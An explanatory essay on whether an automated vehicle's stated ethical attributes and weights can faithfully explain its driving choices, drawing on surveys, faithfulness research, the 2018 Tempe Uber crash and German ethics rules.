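# Explaining an automated vehicle's ethical choices by its stated attributes and weights

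## What it means to explain a vehicle's choice

An automated vehicle drives itself, at least in some conditions, without a human supervising each action. It continually has to choose whether to brake or hold its speed, how close to pass a cyclist, and when to pull out into a gap. Some of these choices make one person safer and put another at greater risk, and after a crash the people affected will want to know why the vehicle acted as it did. The reason can be hard to find because many such vehicles depend on neural networks, which are programs that acquire their behaviour from training data. Nobody has written down the rules by which a network turns a camera image into a steering command.

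One proposed remedy is to have the vehicle choose by a published formula. Designers would list the morally relevant features of a manoeuvre, such as the physical harm it risks or whether it is legal, and give each a number that sets how much it counts. The vehicle would score every available manoeuvre and choose the one with the best total. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, require that, under such a formula, "it can be clearly understood why the AV [automated vehicle] came to this decision". Goodall (2016) had already argued, in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, that if a vehicle chose by explicit calculations of risk, investigators could ask to see those calculations after a crash and use them to trace the vehicle's logic.

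### From sensors to steering

Engineers have traditionally divided the work of driving among separate programs, each of which passes its results to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five steps, which would run roughly as follows in a car coming up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) collect raw data. Perception software uses the data to identify objects and their positions, such as a cyclist ahead, a lane marking and a van coming the other way. Prediction software estimates where the cyclist and the van will be over the next few seconds. The planner then compares the car's options, which are manoeuvres or trajectories such as staying behind, squeezing past within the lane, or crossing the centre line to pass with more room. Finally, the controller converts the chosen path into steering,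 throttle and braking, and the cycle starts again.

If the vehicle makes a moral choice, it seems to happen in the planner, which works only with the output of earlier steps. Kapse notes that an object detector typically outputs a box and a label without the surrounding scene, and that a small mistake such as misreading a traffic light can lead to a wrong path and a collision. If a car brakes hard for a pedestrian who does not exist, its planner may have worked as the designers intended. The perception error then explains the braking, and an account of how the car weighed harm against delay would be accurate but irrelevant.

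### Risk in ordinary driving

Public debate about the ethics of automated vehicles has mostly concerned unavoidable crashes. In one example, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or hit the tunnel entrance and kill its passenger. Goodall accepts that such cases are useful for testing a rule, but he thinks they represent the subject poorly because they offer two options with certain outcomes, while real traffic offers many options with uncertain ones. He focuses instead on how a vehicle positions itself within its lane, how much room it leaves a pedestrian and how closely it follows the car ahead. Each of these choices carries some risk, which he defines as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. Human drivers make these choices by instinct, but a company makes them in software, sometimes years before a crash, and any imbalance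 in the risk then leads to a difference in who gets hurt.

One of his examples comes from a patent on lane positioning. A car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To minimize total harm, it moves away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would be less severe overall. There is no emergency, but over millions of miles truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and nobody asked the drivers of small cars for their consent.

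How much risk a planner can shift in this way depends on the setting. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) tested the same planning method in 683 simulated traffic scenarios with different instructions about whose risk to minimise. One version minimised only the car's own risk, and another minimised the average of that risk and the risk to other road users. With the second version, the car faced about 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk than with the first, and each other road user faced 8.4 to 22.3 per cent less. At one T-junction, the first version turned left ahead of another vehicle, while the second stopped and let it pass. The simulated road users did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain those road users were about its movements, so the percentages should not be applied to real streets. Still, the two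 versions differed only in whose risk they minimised, which a designer controls.

Designers choose such settings whether or not they think of them as ethical. According to *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), motion planning strongly affects how risk is distributed, at least implicitly, and weaker road users may bear more of it. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, list overtaking a cyclist among the routine decisions that ethical models have neglected. An explanation that covered only fatal dilemmas would therefore miss most of the choices by which a vehicle affects people.

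### Attributes, weights and the simplest formula

An attribute is a named, morally relevant feature on which the vehicle scores its options, such as physical harm or legality. A weight is the number that fixes how much a given change in one attribute counts against changes in the others. The formula that combines them into one score or ranking is an ethical goal function. Gros and colleagues give the simplest version as a sum:

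U(x) = Σ w_i u_i(A_i(x))

Here x is a state of the world, in practice the state the vehicle predicts for a given option. A_i(x) is the amount of attribute i in that state, such as the expected injury to a cyclist or the seconds lost. The function u_i converts that amount into a score, so that injuries and seconds can be added together. The vehicle multiplies each score by its weight w_i, adds up the results for all attributes (Σ), and chooses the option with the highest total, U.

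Suppose a car behind a cyclist has two options, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on two attributes. The designers weighted harm at 0.8 and arrival time at 0.2.

| Option | Harm score | Time score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass now | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 + 0.20 = 0.76 |
| Wait behind | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.76 + 0.08 = 0.84 |

The car waits because waiting gains 0.20 on harm and loses only 0.12 on time, which anyone who has the table can work out. With weights of 0.6 for harm and 0.4 for time, the totals would have been 0.82 for passing and 0.73 for waiting, and the same car with the same sensors would have overtaken. A trace is a reconstruction of this kind, showing how the recorded options, attribute values and weights produced the choice.

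Many automated vehicles have no stated attributes and weights from which to build an explanation. A learned policy is a neural network that developers have trained on data to turn sensor input into driving actions, with no written formula for trade-offs. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call a system end-to-end when its developers optimise the whole mapping from inputs to outputs towards a final driving action or motion plan. They may do this by imitation, adjusting the network until its output resembles what human drivers did, or by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and receives rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. ALVINN, an early example from 1989, took in a coarse camera image and laser range readings, passed them through 29 intermediate units and produced a steering direction. Its developers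 had not specified how many seconds of delay were worth a given danger to a cyclist. Any trade-off it made depended on the strengths of many connections, so there was no single number to read off.

Modern learned policies are far larger and less uniform. Guan and colleagues stress that many keep some internal structure, such as maps of occupied space, and that some use language to support their choice of action. Some have even been trained with an ethical formula. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a policy with a cost function that combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm. That formula shaped the network during training, but on the road the network sets the target speed and position, and an outsider who knows the formula still can't tell how much of it the network learned.

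### Three questions after a crash

The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, describes a case it calls the Molly problem. A self-driving vehicle with nobody inside hits a young girl named Molly as she crosses the road alone, and there are no eyewitnesses. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) expect that an explanation of what the vehicle observed, and which road rules and traffic signs it acted on, would give investigators clues to the cause.

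A victim's family would want to know what caused the vehicle's action, whether the action was right, and who will answer for it. The cause is a fact about the software and its inputs. Whether the action was right is a question of ethics or law, and a person could form a view on it from the situation on the road without examining the software. The question of who answers for it concerns people and companies. Omeiza and colleagues distinguish accountability from liability. They define accountability as an obligation to explain one's actions to an authority, which cannot be shared, and liability as legal or financial responsibility.

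An explanation of why a vehicle made a choice may not justify that choice. A car might leave a cyclist plenty of room only because its software mistook her for a parked van. The action would be right, but the true explanation would be an error. If a goal function counted a minute's delay as heavily as a broken leg, a trace would explain the resulting overtake completely without justifying it. Gros and colleagues present their framework, augmented utilitarianism, as a description of the values people hold and not as a theory of what is right, so a choice that follows their formula has at most a society's endorsement.

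Different people need different things from an explanation. A passenger mostly needs a short, plain one at the moment of the action ("waiting for the oncoming van"), to judge whether the car is working as it should. Omeiza and colleagues divide the audience into passengers and pedestrians, engineers, and regulators and insurers, and they do not expect laypeople to quickly understand a model that engineers find transparent. Someone the car has injured needs more than a summary. They need to know what risk the vehicle placed on them, in exchange for what, and whether the stated reason is the one that actually determined the choice, since a claim for damages may depend on it. Investigators need to know what the sensors recorded, which options the planner compared and which software version was running, and ideally they need enough data to run the choice again. A court has to connect all this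 to a standard of conduct and to a defendant. It needs evidence that the other side has had a chance to test, so a fluent account from the manufacturer is not enough.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Omeiza and colleagues define an explanation as information presented intelligibly as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. This definition does not require the reason to be the real one. Researchers who study explanations of AI models call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually produced the action, and plausible if it sounds convincing to a listener. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that an explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's reasoning.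 They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind for that judge, because it could lead the judge to trust reasoning that the model never used.

A listener's approval of an explanation is therefore not evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could recognise the model's real reasoning would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) attributes the preference for plausible explanations to the stories that people construct afterwards to justify what they did. It argues that someone who asks for an explanation of an AI system wants to understand how it made its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision was correct.

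A justification is an argument that an action was right. It may be sound but still unfaithful if it played no part in causing the action. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that likewise distinguishes an accurate description of how a model decided from a correct argument for its answer. Offering a justification is not dishonest in itself, but the justification becomes a rationalisation when someone presents it as the cause of an action that had another cause.

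United States lending law requires a lender who turns down an applicant to state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires that they "relate only to those factors actually scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain that without this requirement a lender could give an innocuous reason for a refusal that was actually based on a protected characteristic such as race. A car maker could similarly cite pedestrian safety for a manoeuvre that the software selected to spare the car's bodywork.

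### Two cars and one statement

Suppose two cars are driving on identical roads when a pedestrian steps out in front of each, and both cars swerve across a solid line to avoid him. Both manufacturers state that the car crossed the line because its goal function gives physical harm a weight of 0.8 and legality a weight of 0.2. The first car's planner did compute both scores for every option and choose the one with the highest weighted total. The second car runs a learned policy that does not contain those weights. After the event, its manufacturer put the facts into the published formula, saw that the formula also favoured the swerve, and wrote the statement.

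The two statements are equally plausible, and both may contain a good justification, but only the first is faithful, while the second is a rationalisation. Nobody could tell them apart from the swerve and the statement alone, because those are the same in both cases.

A counterfactual test can separate the two cars by changing one stated reason and checking whether the action changes as the explanation implies. Weights make the implication exact. With 0.8 on harm and 0.2 on legality, swerving beats braking in lane only while its advantage on the harm score is more than a quarter of its disadvantage on the legality score. An engineer could rerun the scene with the pedestrian a little further from the car's path each time. Once the advantage drops below a quarter of the disadvantage, the first car must stay in its lane. The second car might keep swerving, or might have stopped swerving long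 before, and either result would count against its maker's statement.

The test has limits. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the research on faithfulness rests on an unstated assumption that two models give the same outputs if and only if they reason in the same way. They don't defend the assumption, and the two cars show why it may be wrong. If the second car matched the first in every scene that anyone tried, reruns would never reveal that it contained no weights. Only somebody with access to the software could tell. With neural networks, even access is usually not enough, because reading a network's parameters seldom reveals its reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a language model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers judge faithfulness by indirect measures that rest on different assumptions.

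Shanklin and colleagues prove that two of those measures can also rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One measures how far the model's support for its output falls when the stated reasons are deleted from its input. The other measures how much support is left when only the stated reasons are kept. They think the rankings can conflict because it is seldom clear what an explanation means. "The car waited because of the danger to the cyclist" could mean that it would have passed had the danger been smaller, or that the danger was enough to make it wait whatever the delay. One of these claims could be true of a car when the other is false.

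A written goal function looks attractive because it gives outsiders a decision process they can inspect and a claim precise enough to be proved wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want its transparency checked. They warn that calling a method inherently interpretable is only a claim until someone has verified it, and they hold such methods to the same tests as any other. They would also prefer to grade faithfulness by degree and by situation, which suits vehicles because a trace might be accurate for ordinary overtaking but poor for the half-second before an impact, when emergency systems take over.

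### The claim under examination

Gros and colleagues asked 100 participants which attributes matter, and left the translation into working algorithms to future research. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, a companion study by Gros, Kester and colleagues, then constructs a goal function. Their requirement is still specific enough to examine. Attributes and weights can make clear why a vehicle acted as it did only if five things are true.

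1. The stated attributes are what the vehicle measured. If a statement cites psychological harm and the software held only a pedestrian's distance and speed, the statement names something that never entered the choice.
2. The weights have a definite meaning. A weight of 0.8 on harm is uninformative until somebody has fixed the scale for harm and the scale for whatever competes with it.
3. An analyst can compute each term's part in the choice. For the car behind the cyclist this takes a few subtractions. It becomes harder if the attributes interact, or if a braking rule outside the formula can overrule the total.
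4. The records are those of the actual run. Values that engineers regenerate later, with newer software or cleaner sensor data, belong to a different run even if the car does the same thing in it.
5. Whoever gives the account cannot reshape it. A manufacturer that holds the only copy of the logs, and may owe damages, has a motive to choose which of them to release.

The second of the two swerving cars fails at the third premise because its published weights played no part in the choice, so there is no contribution to compute. The first car meets that premise but could still fail elsewhere. Its harm score might rest on a crude guess about the pedestrian's speed that isn't apparent from the word "harm", or its planner might have overwritten the rejected options a second after the swerve. If its maker published only the crash traces that looked good, each could be faithful and the public could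 still get a false idea of how the car drives.

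## The attributes a vehicle is said to weigh

A vehicle's sensors measure distances, speeds and shapes. Whether its software also measures the attributes named in a published formula depends on how designers define each attribute and how well the software can estimate it in traffic.

### A list adapted from medical ethics

Gros and colleagues, from Utrecht University, Eindhoven University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO, wanted a list of attributes with some basis in theory. They object that the Moral Machine, a large online experiment in which people chose whom an automated vehicle should spare, used features such as age and social status without a clear reason for selecting them. They started instead from biomedical ethics, because doctors also have to decide whom to help when resources are scarce. They compare a vehicle that must endanger either a child or an adult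 to a doctor who has enough medication for only one of two patients.

They organised the list using the theory of dyadic morality from moral psychology. The theory holds that people perceive harm when a thinking agent damages a vulnerable patient, meaning whoever suffers the action. The resulting hierarchy has five levels. The top level separates attributes of the patient, of the vehicle's action and of the vehicle itself as the agent. The second divides these into utility, fairness and cost, and the third into narrower categories such as harm and liability. The fourth holds the attributes that would enter a goal function, and the fifth holds specific instances of them. One branch runs from the patient through utility and harm to perceived vulnerability, and ends in age, disability and gender.

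Among the fourth-level attributes, "fair innings" is the idea that everyone should have the chance to live a certain number of years, which gives a young person a stronger claim than an old one. "Lottery" means the vehicle chooses at random. "Self-preservation" covers only the cost of repairing the vehicle. A patient has "moral responsibility" if they created the danger, for example by crossing without looking. The researchers knew that some of these attributes were controversial and included them so that people could reject them.

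They then recruited 100 people on campus, aged 18 to 34, and paid each €10. The questionnaire covered 11 instances, including a child, a disability, a profession and a time delay. Each instance had one critical scenario, with a high probability of harm, and one non-critical scenario from ordinary driving. In one critical scenario, an empty vehicle with failed brakes approaches a crosswalk where a cashier and a lawyer are crossing. After every scenario, participants rated how relevant each attribute was from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely) and explained their answers. The results cover ten attributes. The paper's abstract gives the number as 11, which is the number of instances.

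| Attribute | Belongs to | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Patient | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | Patient | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | Patient | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Moral responsibility | Patient | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings | Patient | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality | Action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Lottery | Action | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Self-preservation | Vehicle | 2.01 | 3.80 |
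| Arrival time | Vehicle | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | Patient | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Four attributes differed significantly in importance between ordinary driving and critical scenarios, where lives were at stake. Physical and psychological harm mattered more in critical scenarios, while legality and self-preservation mattered less. Self-preservation changed rank the most, falling from second to eighth. The differences for fair innings and arrival time had p-values of about 0.03, which the researchers did not count as significant, a reasonable caution with ten comparisons.

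About half of the participants thought the list was incomplete. They most often said it lacked the effect of a crash on the vehicle's surroundings, so the researchers added environmental harm, which covers damage to property, nature and animals. They also added energy efficiency. The researchers had started from medical ethics, which has no equivalent of either attribute, so they found the gap only through the questionnaire.

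The study gives good evidence that people can tell these attributes apart, but it can't establish which of them a vehicle should use. The researchers call their sample potentially biased and leave that decision to legislators. A rating also differs from a weight, since someone can give both harm and legality a 5 without revealing how much of one they would give up for the other. Even the order of the ratings may depend on the method. *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026) describes further experiments with text, images and 3D video, in which moral priorities shifted between situations and immersive formats encouraged people to focus on outcomes.

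### What "child" stands for

Gros and colleagues report their scores for attributes because they think the instances cannot explain a decision. Their hierarchy lists age under perceived vulnerability, fair innings and social status, and they say it can also be relevant to psychological harm. Someone who finds the word "child" in a vehicle's log can tell what the software recognised, but not why the child counted for more than an adult would have.

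The reason age counts matters because it changes what the vehicle should do next time. Suppose the vehicle has to pass close to either a child or a slow-moving man of 80. If age counts because it makes people vulnerable, both have a special claim to protection. If it counts because of the years a person has already lived, the man has a weaker claim than anyone younger. His family might accept a policy that protects people who cannot get out of the way but reject one that gives old people less weight.

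A counterfactual test could help here. An engineer could replace the child in a simulation with an adult in a wheelchair and see whether the vehicle still gives extra room. But the test works only if the software has some measure of vulnerability other than age. If it calculates both vulnerability (v) and fair innings (f) from one estimate of age, their combined contribution to the goal function is

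w_v u_v(age) + w_f u_f(age) = g(age)

where g is a single function of age. Say a child scores 1 and an adult scores 0 on both attributes. With weights of 0.2 for vulnerability and 0.1 for fair innings, the child adds 0.3 to the total. The child also adds 0.3 if the designers swap the two weights, or if they put 0.3 on vulnerability and drop fair innings altogether. All three versions would drive identically in every scene, yet their traces would cite different reasons.

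Each of those traces would be an accurate record of the arithmetic, but "vulnerability" would only be a label for part of a bonus for being young. For the word to mean more than that, designers would have to measure something other than age. Participants in the study mostly said that people with disabilities deserve protection because they are less able to move out of the way. A vehicle could estimate that ability from how a person moves, without guessing their age.

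### From sensor readings to attributes

Physical harm is the easiest attribute to connect to measurements. Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, use the same definition of risk as Goodall, probability times severity, and apply it to each road user separately. In their worked example, a pedestrian with a collision probability of 0.8 and an estimated harm of 0.9 faces a risk of 0.72. The software can estimate the probability from positions and predicted paths, and the harm from the speed, mass and angle of the impact. Some of these inputs are still guesses. For example, a camera cannot measure mass, so the software has to infer it from whether an object looks like a truck or a pedestrian.

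Other attributes depend on information that the vehicle is unlikely to have. Participants in the Utrecht study connected psychological harm mainly with family status, because more people would grieve for someone with a family. No sensor can detect whether a pedestrian has children at home, so a vehicle could hardly score psychological harm in the sense participants meant, even though they rated it second in critical scenarios. Moral responsibility raises similar problems, because it may depend on whether the pedestrian looked before stepping out, or whether another driver waved her across.

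This uncertainty makes simple categories unreliable. *Response*, a reply to a commentary on experiments with traffic dilemmas in virtual reality, argues that morally relevant factors vary in degree and probability. A system that uses only categories will therefore miss some combinations, draw arbitrary boundaries or grow too large to understand. Someone reading a trace would need to know whether a harm score of 0.5 meant that the software predicted a moderate injury with certainty or a fatal one with a probability of 50%.

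One response is to limit what the vehicle has to recognise. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) propose using only pre-defined parameters to characterise the risk of an accident. They combine these with Ethical Valence Theory, which treats a vehicle's decision as a way of mitigating the claims of different road users. Poszler and colleagues use a simple version of valence in their example, multiplying the risk to a pedestrian by 1.0, to a cyclist by 0.8 and to someone in a motor vehicle by 0.5. The software then has to recognise only the type of road user, which it can still get wrong, and not anyone's age, family or conduct.

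### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV that Uber was testing as an automated vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator behind the wheel was supposed to intervene in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's computations from the vehicle's data and published the sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

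| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path |
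| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how classification affected the paths the software predicted. The software assigned most kinds of object a goal, so it generally expected a vehicle in a lane to continue along that lane. It gave no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as static. It also used an object's previous positions to predict its path, but it discarded them whenever the classification changed. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it therefore treated her as a new object with no history, although she was walking steadily across the road. The software could have predicted a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object it had continually classified as a pedestrian.

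The NTSB describes no published weights in Uber's software, but it is easy to work out what effect they would have had. Suppose the SUV had used a weight of 0.8 for harm and 0.2 for arrival time. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 243 feet (74 metres) away, and its software predicted that the object would travel along the next lane. Holding speed and braking would therefore both have scored 1.00 on harm. If holding speed scored 1.00 on time and braking scored 0.60, their totals would have been 1.00 and 0.92. Raising the weight on harm to 0.99 would still have left holding speed ahead, because the two options did not differ on harm.

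The trace would have shown that the SUV held its speed because braking would have lengthened the trip and made nobody safer. Every number in it would have matched what the software computed, but on the street Herzberg was walking into the SUV's path. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so its status reports would not have alerted a reader to the mistake. The same error would have affected valence factors like those Poszler and colleagues use. The software would have multiplied the risk to Herzberg by 0.5 while it classified her as a vehicle and by 0.8 when it classified her as a cyclist, and the scheme has no factor for "other".

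The SUV had begun to slow slightly by 1.5 seconds before impact. According to the recorded data, the software had planned this two seconds earlier, for a right turn at the next intersection. Without those data, an observer could have taken the slowing for a reaction to the pedestrian.

The SUV's behaviour in the last 1.2 seconds depended on a timing rule in which Uber had in effect weighed false alarms against injuries, a trade-off that no list of attributes would have contained. Avoiding the collision now required harder braking than the software's limit of 7 m/s² (0.71 g), although police determined that the SUV could have averaged 0.92 g on that road. Uber had also programmed the software to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, because it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual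 slowdown, because its designers had not allowed it to brake at the limit merely to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, and the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's claim about its own product, though the NTSB does report that Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. If the claim is right, better perception and prediction would have made the car brake that early, whatever weight the software put on harm.

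The case also shows how hard it would be to score moral responsibility. After 20 months, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and that several contributing factors resulted from Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as a factor and noted that drugs had possibly affected her judgement. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, so its findings do not settle her share of the responsibility. The vehicle would have had less than six seconds to estimate that share, and it had not identified her as a pedestrian.

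### Forbidden and missing attributes

Some attributes may be unacceptable to weigh even if a vehicle can measure them. In 2016 Germany's transport ministry, BMVI, appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others to develop guidelines for automated driving. Rule 9 of BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) prohibits any distinction in unavoidable accidents based on personal features, including age, gender and "physical or mental constitution". It also forbids offsetting victims against one another.

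The commission based this position on human dignity. It cites a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so would treat them as mere instruments. Yet it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. It compares this to vaccination, which is in everyone's interest when nobody knows who will suffer the rare side effects. That argument could not justify a rule that disfavoured the old, because old people would know in advance that they would lose. The commission did not agree on cases in which several people are already in danger and the vehicle can save only some of them.

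Rule 9 conflicts with part of the Utrecht list. Fair innings distinguishes people by age, and the study tested perceived vulnerability mainly through disability, which falls under physical constitution. Participants rated both above 3 in critical scenarios, where the rule would apply. The rule does not forbid a vehicle from giving a slow walker more room in ordinary traffic, when an accident is still avoidable. Poszler and colleagues, one of whom (Lütge) sat on the commission, comply with the rule by classifying people as pedestrians, cyclists or occupants of vehicles. They would calculate risk from physical properties such as mass and motion.

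An explicit formula makes such a ban easier to enforce. *Response* points out that designers who have fitted an interpretable model to people's choices can remove individual factors from it to comply with the law. A regulator could then check that the formula contains no term for age. But age could still affect the result through another attribute, for instance if the software used a pedestrian's height to estimate injuries. Attributes missing from the formula can also affect the result through perception. Poszler and colleagues warn that object detectors may struggle to recognise people with darker skin, and that lidar detects trucks more easily than pedestrians. If the software overlooks someone, the formula assigns them no risk. A faithful trace would not include skin colour, so an investigator would have to compare outcomes across groups of people to discover the problem.

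Leaving an attribute out can also distort the ones that remain. The BMVI commission gives human life priority over property, but it concedes that property damage, such as an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, could in turn injure people. A vehicle that scored only direct physical harm would score hitting the tanker as harmless to people. The commission kept the rule because it was technically feasible and would prevent harm in most cases. In its view, no vehicle at the time had all the information needed to reliably assess an accident's consequences.

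Even the permitted attributes need definitions that a computer can apply. Poszler and colleagues list the value-laden terms in their own model that someone still has to turn into numbers or technical measures:

- the duties that a vehicle must fulfil
- the maximum acceptable collision probability and estimated harm
- the classes of road user and their valence factors
- the principles for distributing risk, and the weight of each

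They suggest starting from indicators such as time to collision, from limits in other fields such as radiation protection, and from discussions among experts.

One duty is not to endanger other road users' lives. For illustration, this is expressed as a maximum risk of 0.2 per person, though real limits would have to be far lower. If the vehicle cannot stay below the limit, it switches to a "hazard situation" mode in which it considers only risk to people and ignores comfort and mobility. A small increase in estimated risk, from 0.19 to 0.21, could therefore remove several attributes from the decision.

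The Utrecht participants did not make so sharp a distinction. In critical scenarios they gave legality 2.42 and damage to the vehicle 2.01, on a scale where 1 meant irrelevant. The researchers also let them decide what "critical" meant, whereas a vehicle's designers have to define it. If a trace shows that comfort contributed nothing to a choice, the options may have been equally comfortable, or the vehicle may have crossed a threshold beyond which its designers had chosen to ignore comfort.

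## What a weight means and where it comes from

If a trace lists a vehicle's weights without their scales, a reader cannot tell how much of one attribute the vehicle would give up for another. Researchers who try to get weights from the public have also found that the weights depend on how they ask.

### What a second costs

Suppose designers give delay a weight of 0.2 and score it linearly, from 1 for no delay to 0 for the longest delay they consider. If the longest delay is 10 seconds, each second takes 0.2 / 10 = 0.02 off an option's total. If it is 100 seconds, each second takes off only 0.002, even though the published weight is still 0.2.

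Changing the range of an attribute's scale can reverse a decision even if the weights stay the same. With weights of 0.6 for harm and 0.4 for time, the car behind the cyclist overtook, because passing scored 0.82 and waiting scored 0.73. On a 10-second scale, the time score of 0.40 for waiting would represent a six-second delay. On a 100-second scale, the same delay would score 0.94, which would raise the total for waiting to about 0.95, and the car would stay behind the cyclist.

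The harm scale matters even more. Suppose a car gives harm a weight of 0.8 and delay a weight of 0.2, and scores delay on a 10-second scale. One second of delay then counts for 0.02. If the worst harm score means certain death, the car will save one second even when doing so adds up to a 1-in-40 chance of killing someone, because 0.02 / 0.8 = 0.025. If the worst score means a one-in-a-million chance of death, the limit is 1 in 40 million. In either case, the manufacturer could truthfully advertise that safety has a weight of 0.8.

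A manufacturer could also describe the same car with different weights. Say the weights are 0.8 for harm and 0.2 for delay, and the delay scale runs to 10 seconds. If the manufacturer stretches that scale to 100 seconds and multiplies the weight on delay by ten, each second of delay counts as much as before. When the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.29 for harm and 0.71 for delay. The car drives exactly as it did for delays of up to 10 seconds, but the weights now make delay look more important than harm.

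Decision analysts, who study how to make choices with several objectives, avoid this problem by asking for trade-offs. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to make up for achieving less on another. "One second for a 1-in-40-million chance of death" is a trade-off, and it stays the same however anyone draws the scales. A manufacturer could publish its weights in this form, or publish them with the ends and shape of each scale so that readers could work out the trade-offs.

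### Stated weights and forgotten ranges

If designers simply ask people how important each attribute is, the answers will probably not reflect the ranges. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, quotes Keeney's description of this insensitivity as "the most common critical mistake". In one of Baron's examples, Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips asked people what they would pay for devices that made a car safer. The average offer was only 20% higher for a device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. Anyone who used these answers to price a unit of risk would get a figure two and a half times as high from the weaker device.

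Directly stated weights have the same weakness. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) had people weigh salary against holidays. As Baron describes it, the range of vacation days doubled from 10–20 to 5–25, but people who assigned weights directly gave holidays no more importance than before. People did better when they had to compare the two ranges, or adjust one until it matched the other. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports Fischer's results on an index where 1 means people fully adjusted their weights to the range and 0 means they didn't adjust them at all. Direct weighting scored 0.12, comparing the ranges 0.62, and matching them between 0.63 and 0.78.

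These people may have had a sensible range in mind that differed from the one they were shown. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives*, concluded from two experiments that people think of plausible ranges and don't want to change their weights when they regard a change in the options as spurious. Their answers would then be meaningful only to someone who knew those ranges. However, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than the others.

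Monat recommends fixing each scale once, from the best to the worst value that the decision-maker can imagine. He contrasts this with local scales, which run from the best to the worst of the available options. In his example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. On a local scale, the cheapest car scores 10 out of 10 on price and the most expensive scores 0. The cheapest car wins, although the others are better on everything else and the difference in price is trivial.

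A planner that used local scales would make the same mistake many times a minute. If three paths differed in injury risk by one in a million, their harm scores would still run from 0 to 1. A moment later, the same scores might represent a difference of one in ten. Anyone who saw only the scores and weights could not tell the two choices apart. A computer can easily compare 0.000001 with 0.000002, so a planner does not need local scales for the reason Monat attributes to Fischer, which is that small differences are hard to see on a wide scale. That reason applies to a person filling in a form.

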